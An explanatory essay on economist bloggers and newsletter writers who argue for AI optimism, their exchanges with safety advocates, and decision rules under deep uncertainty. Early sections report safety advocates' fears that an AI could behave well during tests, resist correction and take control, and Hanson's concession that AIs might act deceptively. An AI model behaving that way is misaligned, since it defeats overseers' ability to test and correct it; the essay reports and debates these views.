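# Economist Blogs and Policy Newsletters That Argue for AI Optimism

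## Who are the optimist writers, and what do they claim about AI?

The AI-optimist writers are a loose group of economists and policy analysts, nearly all working in the United States, who expect AI to do more good than harm and mostly oppose strict early regulation of it. They publish on personal blogs and on Substack, a platform for email newsletters that readers can pay for. Several had blogged about economics for years before AI became a political subject. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about ten thousand people signed a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for a six-month moratorium on AI research. Some of the optimist economists wrote against it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and takes AI risk seriously himself, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry about the risk peaked in 2023 and 2024. By 2025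 and 2026, he writes, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, so the optimists now argue from a stronger political position than when they started.

### What safety advocates fear

Safety advocates think AI could cause catastrophe and want action now. Engineers train a modern AI model on enormous amounts of data and reward it for good results, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and the goals it learns may differ from the ones they intended. The advocates argue that this mismatch is only a nuisance in a weak system but is dangerous in one that plans better than people do, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. Such a system would have reason to behave well during tests and resist correction afterwards, and its makers could lose control of it permanently.

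Another fear is misuse, in which a model with no strange goals of its own helps a person who wants to do harm. Noah Smith, one of the optimists, cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8%. Making a weapon takes more than troubleshooting, but troubleshooting is one of the steps where an amateur would otherwise get stuck.

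The advocates themselves disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reduces their thesis to two claims: AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and this has a nontrivial chance of ending in human extinction. He notes that "nontrivial" could mean 5 percent or 85 percent. People in the debate use p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is at the moderate end. He says in a California State Senate press release that AI "could potentially cause catastrophes in the near future" and that leaders of the big AI companies agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the other end, has called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research. Scott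 Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, describes Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as "self-explanatorily titled."

Yudkowsky is also the best known of the rationalist writers, who come from the community around the forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Another, Zvi Mowshowitz, writes a long weekly newsletter on AI news. They like to state their beliefs as probabilities. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), for instance, Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The optimists do much of their arguing with this community, often on friendly terms.

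### Four claims under one label

Four of the optimists teach economics at George Mason University in Virginia: Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok, Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan. Cowen also chairs the university's Mercatus Center, which The Book Haven, a Stanford literary blog, describes as a free-market research center. Caplan is a senior research fellow there, and Dean Ball, Adam Thierer and Samuel Hammond previously worked there. Because these seven writers have ties to the same institution, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

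These writers are all called optimists, but they agree less than that implies. One may think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and another that nobody can know its probability. A third may accept the danger but hold that regulation would make things worse, and a fourth may think other risks deserve more attention. These claims require different evidence, and refuting one doesn't necessarily refute the others.

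Hanson makes the fullest case that catastrophe is unlikely. He blogs at Overcoming Bias and is an associate professor at George Mason University, which lists nine years as a research programmer before his academic career. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he expects "lawful capitalism," in which many organizations supply many competing AIs. These organizations and their customers pay for most failures, so both have reason to test and monitor the AIs. He answers the objection that AIs will lack human kindness by arguing that people refrain from robbing and killing each other mainly because of law and social disapproval, not kindness. He adds that whoever starts a violent grab for property has to fear being the target of the next one. He concedes that AIs might behave deceptively when they can get away with it, but says that people might too, which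 is why we test both in unusual situations.

Caplan, who writes the newsletter Bet On It, makes a shorter version of the case in *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except...*, a review of a film about a murderous robot. He argues that AGIs will obey their owners because virtually all customers want obedience, so makers design for it. That incentive is real, and safety advocates mostly accept that companies want obedient machines, but they doubt that companies know how to build them, which customer demand doesn't settle. Caplan admits he has no new argument that would calm his worried friends, and he renews his standing offer to bet against the end of the world.

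Brian Chau, who writes From the New World, makes a different argument for optimism. An undated note at Reason, a libertarian magazine, lists him as executive director of Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group. In a post on the forecast *AI 2027*, he writes that every major research field eventually reaches diminishing returns and that AI research is already getting harder. He calls the forecast's extinction scenario "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality." If his argument about diminishing returns holds, dangerous systems would come later, but whether they would obey anyone remains an open question.

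Cowen claims that the probability is unknowable. He and Tabarrok write Marginal Revolution, one of the most widely read economics blogs, and he holds the Holbert L. Harris Chair of Economics at George Mason, according to the Mercatus Center. In a 2023 essay that The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he recommends "radical agnosticism" about where AI leads. He still expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, and he has funded some research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. He also thinks the burden of proof is on those who worry about AI. His note on a 2023 podcast with Russ Roberts includes the host's summary of his view, which is that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. The essay gives Cowen's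 position, not necessarily Tabarrok's. Tabarrok shares the blog's general enthusiasm for innovation but is less prominent in the debate about extinction risk.

Ball is the clearest example of a writer who takes the dangers of AI seriously but also fears the remedies. He writes Hyperdimensional and, according to his biography, was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration issued in July 2025. He has been OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures since July 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where he remains a non-resident fellow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%." In this debate, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though Ball doubts the godlike version that can do anything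 overnight.

Ball gives low but nonzero odds to a model deciding on its own to turn against humanity. Though his degree is in history, he argues as an economist might that the great conquerors of the modern era are businesses, so an AI that wanted power would do better to create wealth than to start a war. He thinks the risk of misuse is real, and he mocks the idea that suing the terrorist after a pandemic would be an adequate response. He also describes a future in which AIs do nearly all the mental work while a few people collect rents. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked how he squares all this with opposing most regulation, Ball cited path dependency. He said we are too far from understanding the problem, and rules that governments write now could lock in the outcome they were meant to prevent. This is a serious argument against bad early rules, but it is less helpful for deciding what to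 do if the danger arrives before we understand it.

Thierer holds the more familiar free-market form of the same position. He is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, and presents his views more in policy papers and testimony than in a newsletter. He warned a House subcommittee on AI regulation that European rules and state laws, above all California's, would together constrain American developers. In September 2025, he urged another subcommittee to have Congress promptly set one national policy framework. A good part of this federal law's purpose would be to limit other laws.

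Hammond, who writes Second Best, is closer to the safety advocates than anyone else on this list. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor. He is director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and remains a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, another think tank. He expects AI to become very powerful and to strain governments and other institutions that cannot adapt in time, which is partly why he distrusts broad early regulation.

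Smith is an optimist about AI who still worries about serious dangers, though a machine uprising is not his main concern. He has a doctorate in economics, taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg before he went full time with Noahpinion, which he calls "explicitly a techno-optimist blog". In February 2026 he still thought an army of hostile robots was highly unlikely any time soon. His biggest worry is that a terrorist could use AI to design a set of lethal viruses and hack automated laboratories into producing them. He worries less about famine, which could follow if AI-written software stopped running farm machinery and too few people could still repair it. He doubts this would happen because rival companies' AIs could probably fix what a rogue one broke.

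Two other economics writers play smaller roles. James Pethokoukis, long at the American Enterprise Institute, writes Faster, Please! to promote economic growth, and he treats AI mainly as a source of it. He also presents the opposing case to his readers. One issue discusses a paper on the economics of p(doom) by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, which Pethokoukis reads as an argument for shutting AI down. Arnold Kling, an economist with a doctorate from MIT, writes the newsletter In My Tribe. He is more interested in what people can do with language models than in whether the models will kill anyone, so he fits best with those who think attention should go to something other than that risk.

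### Neighbors and doubters

Optimism of this kind does not depend on thinking AI is weak. Cowen called AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance" in his 2023 essay, and in his February 2026 column for The Free Press he described AIs that build their own code as a historic breakthrough. Ball is impatient with the doubters. In a thread that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #162*, he wrote that belief in AI "hitting a wall" was fading among American elites but still common in academia and among the governments of middle-sized powers. The writer Cory Doctorow, by contrast, does think AI is weak. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he argues that AI is not intelligent, that present methods will not make it so, and that worrying about intelligent machines is at best a distraction and at worst a marketing ploy.

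Some optimists' arguments depend on AI staying weak. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labor economics midterm, and he compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. That forecast of weak AI is hard to reconcile with his later description of AIs as superhuman servants. Chau's argument about diminishing returns also leans toward weak AI. Anyone who relies on AI staying weak has to drop the argument once AI becomes strong, a problem Hanson's and Ball's arguments don't have.

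The most developed case from outside economics is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to include even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three processes that people often conflate: the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by firms and people. Each has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not transform the economy as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, and they think a growing share of human work over that time will consist of controlling AI.

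Narayanan and Kapoor overlap with the economists on policy. They argue that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and they prefer resilience, meaning a society that can absorb shocks and recover. They disagree with Ball and Cowen about the technology itself, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They acknowledge that they are stating a worldview and have not answered every objection or attached probabilities to their forecasts.

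Yglesias, a policy journalist who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, takes a position between the optimists and the safety advocates. He finds it a little embarrassing for safety advocates that their view and the optimists' lead to such similar investment advice. He also faults the optimists for calling everyone with a safety concern a "doomer" and then wondering why these people don't act as if the world were ending.

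### Arguing by newsletter

Smith publishes about five posts a week without peer review, whereas an economics journal article takes months or years and its author must answer referees' objections before it appears. Blogging favors quick responses in a personal voice. Kling once complained, in *Road to sociology watch*, that all the Substack writers he followed seemed to have gone to the same training seminar on sounding conversational. A blogger's mood can also affect the posts. On February 13, 2026, Smith published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, a gloomy piece about humanity losing control of its destiny. Readers asked what had changed his mind, and within days he explained that his pet rabbit's illness was part of the reason.

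But the same follow-up post has a section on what he got wrong in 2023, and few journal authors correct themselves as plainly or as soon. He had treated language models as able only to talk, and didn't foresee that they would write and run code.

Sound audience figures are scarce, and they are a weaker guide to influence than who the readers are. Smith recalls in *Why I left Bloomberg* (2025) that he had 70 paying subscribers in his first week, while Yglesias drew thousands. The Free Press's editor reprinted Cowen's post and called it the best essay she had read on the subject. Ball was writing Hyperdimensional before the White House hired him. Wiblin, whose podcast is on the safety advocates' side of the debate, told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he had spent thousands of hours on Marginal Revolution and that Cowen had perhaps influenced him more than any other writer.

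## Does deep uncertainty about AI weigh against acting on extinction risk?

The case for "radical agnosticism" first appeared in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 Marginal Revolution essay that Cowen republished in The Free Press. The argument depends on uncertainty so deep that nobody can give well-founded probabilities, which economists call radical or Knightian uncertainty.

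### Cowen's argument

Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody at the start of printing, or of the fossil fuel era, had much idea of the changes to come. People are no better now at predicting the long-run effects of a radical technology.
2. Every specific future for AI is therefore unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility, but so is everything else that anyone might imagine, and it deserves no special alarm.
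3. Arguing at length about the future makes people gloomier whatever the truth is, because destruction is easier to describe than the way a working society hangs together.
4. The stability that most living Americans grew up with, meaning American dominance abroad and no truly radical new technology, is ending anyway. Standing still is not an option.
5. Since upheaval is coming in any case, we should go ahead with AI and at least get something for our trouble.

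Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers with the fourth step of his argument, that we will face radical uncertainty whatever we decide about AI. He expects large benefits from cheaper intelligence, including help against other existential risks, and sees no case for waiting while China catches up.

He still supports the kind of alignment research he has helped fund. In another Marginal Revolution post, from April 2023, he wrote that he was "all for" funding AI safety but thought safety was inseparable from AI progress, since nobody takes a real interest in the safety of a technology that isn't advancing.

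The claim that long argument breeds pessimism is the most original of the five, and it is probably partly right. Destruction can be described in one word, "boom", while an account of how billions of people adjust to a new technology never feels finished. This bias is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, perhaps from 30% to 15%, but Cowen offers no evidence that the right correction is much larger. Someone also still has to check whether a particular argument for danger is sound, since the existence of the bias doesn't answer that.

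### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander soon responded on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander admits that he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, so he considers three readings and rejects them all, using the hypothetical example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

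Perhaps Cowen is appealing to base rates. Hardly anything kills off a species of eight billion, so anyone who thinks AI will do it needs a strong argument, which nobody has under deep uncertainty. Alexander points out that nobody has a base rate for alien starships either, and that wouldn't make one safe to ignore. One can always choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, but the choice determines the answer. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since it began farming, and none has killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. Alexander also counts about a dozen cases where an intelligent species produced a more intelligent one, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a rate of about 100%.

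His species count is loose, since one species evolving into another is not the same as a massacre. But the count only has to show that the choice of reference class needs defending, and Cowen doesn't defend his in this essay. Hanson, who also relies on historical trends, defends his choice at more length elsewhere. The inventions have another weakness as evidence, because only survivors can look back on a technology. The record would show no extinctions whether the past risks had been small or large.

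Another reading is that extinction is one scenario among many, so its probability must be small. Alexander lists some things the aliens might want, such as to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us, or settle on Venus. By this reasoning, if he can think of 99 harmless scenarios, the chance of death falls to 1%, and if he can think of enough others, it falls below 0.5%.

The problem with giving every possible outcome equal weight is that the probability of extinction then depends on how we divide up the outcomes, even if we learn nothing new about AI. With only two outcomes, "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out," extinction has a 50% chance. If we split survival into 99 separate outcomes, such as abundance, stagnation and a global surveillance state, the chance of extinction drops to 1%. If we keep survival as one outcome and split extinction into 99, such as an engineered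 virus and a war, the chance of extinction rises to 99%.

The argument still fails if the stories have unequal probabilities. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and the 99 survival stories share the other 90%. Each survival story then has about a 0.9% chance on average, so Cowen would be right that every specific happy future is unlikely, but extinction would be eleven times as likely as the average one. The total probability of all the stories that end in extinction is what matters, and Cowen never estimates it.

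A more charitable reading is that he distrusts long chains of reasoning, since he doesn't literally count scenarios and he makes fun of nine-part arguments for doom. That distrust is reasonable, because every step has to hold. If nine independent steps each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 13%. That's a good reason to doubt someone who is certain of doom. But a 13% chance of human extinction is far from negligible, and if several different arguments lead to that conclusion, refuting one doesn't refute the others.

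The last reading is that anything unproven counts as zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID pandemic, when, in his telling, doctors found no studies of whether the new virus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence it could, though there was no evidence that it couldn't, either. He argues that someone without proof has to make a best guess, and in 2023 his own was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He asks what probability Cowen means by a "distant possibility". It could be 33%, the 5–10% that Alexander reports as the median answer in a survey of AI researchers, or 1%, but Cowen doesn't say.

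Alexander is less convincing when he argues that you should give a statement a 50% probability if you know nothing at all about it, as with "bloxors are greeblic." This rule has the same defect as counting scenarios, because the result depends on how you divide the possibilities. If bloxors could be greeblic, florbic or neither, treating the three options equally gives each a third. Alexander says he reached his 33% for AI by thinking about the question for a long time, so that number doesn't depend on the rule. But the defect does mean that he can't get a high number from ignorance alone, just as Cowen can't get a low one.

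### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz went through Cowen's essay line by line. He shares much of Cowen's outlook: he wants more growth and less regulation almost everywhere, and he thought the direct risks of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, were fully acceptable. He disagrees with Cowen about AI that is smarter than people, which he doesn't regard as just another tool. He argues that something smarter and faster than humans that can copy itself and pursue goals will by default end up in control of the future, and that most of the ways this could go are terrible for us.

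If he is right, extinction is an outcome of many different scenarios, not one of the specific scenarios that Cowen finds so unlikely. A forecaster could get nearly all the details wrong and still be right about the outcome. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about fire. Early humans could not have foreseen the steam engine, but they could fairly have predicted that people with fire would harness more of nature, multiply and dominate the other animals. He suggests that the Greeks made roughly this forecast in the myth of Prometheus, where the gods forbid humans fire, fearing that humans will displace them.

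The weakest part of his reply is his argument that true agnosticism should frighten us because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain nothing we value. Predicting doom this way has the same flaw as inferring safety from the number of possible futures. Companies don't pick their AI systems at random from all possible minds. They train them on human writing and keep the versions that customers like. We can't learn from either man's agnosticism whether this gives an AI the right goals or only teaches it to act as if it had them, because that is a factual question about training.

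Mowshowitz's response to the plane analogy is stronger. He accepts that AI won't stand still, and he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he argues that someone who learns that everyone must eventually board some plane has a reason to work on airplane safety first rather than take the next flight. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a 50% gamble may be unavoidable. In that case, he writes, people should admit that they are taking a 50% gamble and not pretend that an undefined risk is close to zero.

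### Cowen asks for a model

In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen described asking GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that uses a formal model to show that the risk from AGI is high. GPT-4 named a report on malicious use and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Cowen concluded that no such paper existed. He wrote that he had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz point to one, although they cite many sources on other subjects. He argued that if the chance of extinction were even 30%, surely somebody could model the basic mechanics. In an interview that spring he contrasted AI with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models and test them against data.

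This is a fair complaint about the literature in 2023. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and was on the other side of the debate, largely accepted it in a comment that Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution. Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had been slow to write formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. His own paper aimed to establish power-seeking AI as a credible hypothesis, and he thought that most people who found it credible would want to investigate further, whether they put the odds at 10% or 90%. Economists have since tried modeling the problem, including Growiec and Prettner in the paper on p(doom) that Pethokoukis discussed.

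Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) explains why such requests are hard to satisfy. Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks and later came to doubt that such work was wise, describes three "persuasion paradoxes." If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, then finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing enough argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, which would make the argument look wrong. And people who can think of a detailed way to kill everyone are, sensibly, reluctant to publish it. He also suspects that economists have little sense, compared with physicists and chemists, of how much destructive potential is hidden in the physical world. Before anyone understood nuclear fission, it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry,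 could destroy a city.

Nielsen's paradoxes explain why the evidence for extinction risk is thin, but they aren't evidence themselves. People who worried about witches could also have explained why proof was hard to get. Nielsen concedes that it's reasonable to demand a detailed argument, and he notes that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt specific claims about fissionable materials rather than an intuition.

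Cowen concedes that the missing paper doesn't show that the claims of extreme risk are wrong. He has moved from saying that nobody can know the probability to saying that the other side hasn't proved it is high. Neither claim is enough for someone who has to decide what to do about AI next year.

### One decision under different rules

Other respected thinkers share Cowen's view that some probabilities can't be known. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Cass Sunstein (2024) draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes similarly wrote that the odds in roulette can be calculated, but said "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years.

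Milton Friedman thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid, because we can treat people as if they assign a probability to every event and infer it from their choices. Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet dogs can still face dangers whose odds they don't know. He asks on what basis anyone could say that the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10% and not 60%.

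Keynes gives less support to Cowen's argument from fire and printing. Keynes listed habits people use to cope with uncertainty, including treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies. Sunstein's example is someone who reasons that AI won't do horrific harm because past innovations didn't. Keynes had a low opinion of such habits and expected them to collapse. If AI is as unprecedented as Cowen believes, we can't learn much about it from the good outcomes of earlier inventions.

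Knight and Keynes left no agreed rule for acting under deep uncertainty, and decision science still has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to US federal rulemaking since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that it fails to account for harms whose probability nobody can quantify. The choice of rule can determine whether action is justified, as a simple case shows.

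Suppose a precaution would cost 1% of the world's output every year from now on. Without it, the probability that AI causes extinction is between 0.1% and 30%. Assume for now that the precaution removes the whole risk and that extinction counts only as the loss of all output. This understates the harm, since people want to be alive for reasons besides production.

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose output is 100 and taking the precaution guarantees 99. Going without it yields 99.9 on average if the risk is 0.1%, and 70 if the risk is 30%. The break-even risk is 1%, which falls inside that range, so the rule can't determine whether to take the precaution until someone settles on a number for the risk.

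However, even a small weight on the highest figure can justify the precaution. A person who gives 97% weight to the lowest figure and 3% to the highest has an average risk of almost exactly 1%, and with any more weight on the highest, the precaution is worth taking. So an agnostic who can't rule out a 30% risk has a reason to take the precaution, and raising the top of the range strengthens that reason. A strict follower of Knight would refuse to weight the figures at all, but then couldn't use expected value to reject the precaution either.

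Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on how much of the risk it removes. If the risk is *p* and the precaution removes a fraction *f* of it, expected output is 99 × (1 − *p* + *pf*) with the precaution and 100 × (1 − *p*) without it. The precaution is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + 99*f*). This threshold is about 2% for a measure that removes half the risk and about 9% for one that removes a tenth. For one that removes a hundredth, it is about 50%, which is outside the range.

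Maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 99 with a perfect precaution and 0 without it, so maximin favors the precaution, and would do so even if it cost half of all output. But if the precaution only reduces the risk, extinction remains the worst outcome either way, and the rule ranks the two options equally. Someone who followed maximin literally would therefore pay almost anything for a perfect precaution but have no reason to pay for one that removed 99% of the danger. A softer version calculates expected value using the worst *probability* in the range, 30%, and favors even a mediocre precaution.

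Finally, a decision maker can leave out any risk that nobody can quantify. This treats the danger as zero, so a precaution appears to have costs but no benefits, and the decision maker rejects it however large the risk really is. Farber (2011) reports in *Uncertainty* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. It refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements, on the grounds that it couldn't quantify the risk.

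| Rule | Precaution removes all the risk | Precaution removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Take it if the risk is above 1% | Take it if the risk is above about 9% |
| Maximin | Take it | No preference |
| Expected value at the worst probability (30%) | Take it | Take it |
| Ignore unquantifiable risks | Refuse it | Refuse it |

Only the rule of ignoring unquantifiable risks leads to rejecting the precaution across the whole range. It's also the hardest rule to defend, because it bases a decision on how well people have measured a danger instead of how large the danger may be. Cowen doesn't endorse this rule, but it's hard to see how else he gets from "nobody knows" to "take the plunge" without assigning extinction some probability or arguing that precautions would fail.

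Sunstein's paper also discusses maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best upside. This is reasonable when the options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside. Cowen's question of whether we "get something for our trouble" has this form: if chaos is coming regardless, we should choose the chaos that brings benefits. The argument works only if the worst outcomes are similar. The end of American dominance would be grave for many people, but they could recover from it, whereas no one could recover from extinction.

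### Uncertainty about the remedies

Despite these objections, Cowen's agnosticism supports the narrower claim that uncertainty can count against a drastic measure, even though it does nothing to show that AI is safe. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of restricting it either. A precaution might fail, lose benefits larger than anyone expected, or create a new danger.

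Sunstein (2020) takes a similar view. *Maximin* calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. His later paper borrows a test from the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, under which it makes sense to guard against the worst case when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst case is intolerable, and we care little about what we would give up. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. A precaution that costs 1% of output comes fairly close to passing, at least for anyone who finds the threat realistic. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI does not, because, as Sunstein notes, eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

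The history of AI safety offers an example of a precaution with unforeseen effects. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen quoted a LessWrong post by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who wrote that the alignment and rationality communities had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they would have felt better about a world without any of the three. If this is right, people who set out to make AI safe helped start the race they feared. Cowen predicted a similar reversal, arguing that talk of doomsday would put AI under the control of the national security establishment, which safety advocates might not want.

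Suppose the extinction risk is 10%, and a sweeping pause would either cut it to 5% or, by driving research into secret military programs, raise it to 15%. If both are equally likely, the average risk stays at 10%, so the pause has a cost but no benefit. If the odds are 60 to 40 that it helps, the average risk falls to 9%, which is worth about 1.1% of output. A pause that permanently cost 1% of output would then be barely worthwhile, while one that cost 10% would have to remove the entire risk just to break even. The average risk is still about 10% in both scenarios, however, which gives little reason for optimism.

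*The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, which Cowen published in 2006, contains both the best statement of this position and the best reply to it. He asked whether our ignorance of the distant future should stop us from judging actions by their consequences, and concluded that we should hold firmly to very important ends but be tentative about the means. He compared choosing a policy to betting on a slightly crooked roulette wheel, where one should back the favored number but still expect to lose most of the time. Someone who accepted this would be wary of any confident plan to control AI for decades.

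But Cowen spends most of the paper arguing that deep uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the stakes are large. He imagines a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping him will alter who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might be a future Hitler. We should obviously stop him anyway, because both choices have unknowable consequences but only letting him proceed would destroy Manhattan.

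In another case, a million children have smallpox and doctors have two experimental remedies. Each may cure anywhere from 300,000 to 600,000 of them, and there is only a slight reason to think one is better. The doctors should use that one. This would still be true if each remedy might cure anywhere from none of the children to all of them.

The AI case isn't quite the same. Everyone knows what danger the bomber poses and how to stop it, and in the smallpox case the children are already ill. Cowen could say that AI safety has neither an identified bomber nor a tested remedy. But by his own standard, even a slight idea about major consequences is enough to act on. To meet that standard, a safety advocate needs some reason to think that a particular measure is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. This seems easy to argue for testing models before release, or for the alignment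 research that Cowen funds. It is much harder to argue for a worldwide halt, which would affect politics and military competition, though the stakes could justify attempting one.

Another part of the reply concerns the difference between mistakes we can correct and mistakes we can't. In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart rejects the strong precautionary principle, under which regulators must ban or control any activity with an uncertain risk of serious harm. He agrees with Cowen that uncertainty as such does not justify precaution. But he thinks regulators should consider the public's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead.

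A temporary delay costs much less than a permanent restriction. If a precaution costs 1% of output for one year, and extinction would cost fifty years of output, the break-even risk falls from 1% to 0.02%, well below the bottom of the range in the earlier example. The delay has to produce something, such as better tests or a clearer idea of the models' goals, or it only postpones the same risk. It also has to end. Ball's warning about path dependency applies here, because governments often keep rules long after the reason for them has gone, and a one-year measure that lasts thirty years costs far more. Writing an expiry date into the law would help if legislators didn't extend it.

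## Why do economists tend to expect gradual change?

Despite his radical agnosticism, Cowen has been telling audiences in 2026 that AI will raise US economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. He reaches that forecast through habits of thought that most economists learn in their training, and economists who disagree with him about much else arrive at similar numbers. These habits give good reason to expect AI to change the economy over decades, but they are less directly relevant to whether AI could kill everyone.

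### Bottlenecks

When a machine gets much better at something, economists ask what else production needs. The scarcest input limits output, so if intelligence becomes abundant, growth then depends on energy, laboratories, law and people's willingness to change how they work.

Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to reach patients, with two spent finding a promising molecule and eight on laboratory work, trials and approval. If AI makes the search a hundred times faster, the two years shrink to about a week, but the medicine still takes just over eight years. A company that runs such projects one after another therefore gets only about 25% more medicines per decade. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. Here that is 1/(0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25, and even an instant search would hardly increase it.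 But the gain depends heavily on how long the slow part takes. If AI also cut the eight years to one, the company would get nearly ten times as many medicines.

Cowen applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In a May 2026 talk covered in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimated that government, higher education, health care and nonprofits make up 40% to 50% of US output and will adjust very slowly. He contrasted his forecast with the 20% or 40% growth that some people in Silicon Valley expect. In Sana's interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he said startups will often have to displace existing institutions, which can take a generation. He also expects AI to produce more biological ideas than anyone can test by simulation, so science will need millions of people to run experiments.

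The slow sectors alone can't explain such a low forecast. If half the economy kept growing at 2% and the other half grew at 20%, the whole would grow by 11% in the first year. Cowen's forecast therefore requires most of the remaining economy to be slow too. As a precedent, he cites the late 1990s, when, by his account, better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He grants that AI is far better than that software, but thinks the pace of human adoption limits its effect. He says he would revise this judgment about institutions immediately if he saw inefficient ones rushing to use AI.

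Even an extra half a percentage point of annual growth makes the economy about 16% larger after thirty years, and Cowen thinks growth statistics miss much of what a new technology does. If AI cures pancreatic cancer, the price of a cure falls from infinity to some finite sum, and nobody knows how to put that into a growth rate. He prefers to compare AI to electricity, which took about forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. He says each year will feel fairly normal, but after thirty years people will marvel at how different the world is.

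Other economists get explosive growth from standard theory by assuming that human labor no longer limits growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In some models, AI automates both production and research, so more output funds more machines, and the automated research produces ideas that raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, calculated that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

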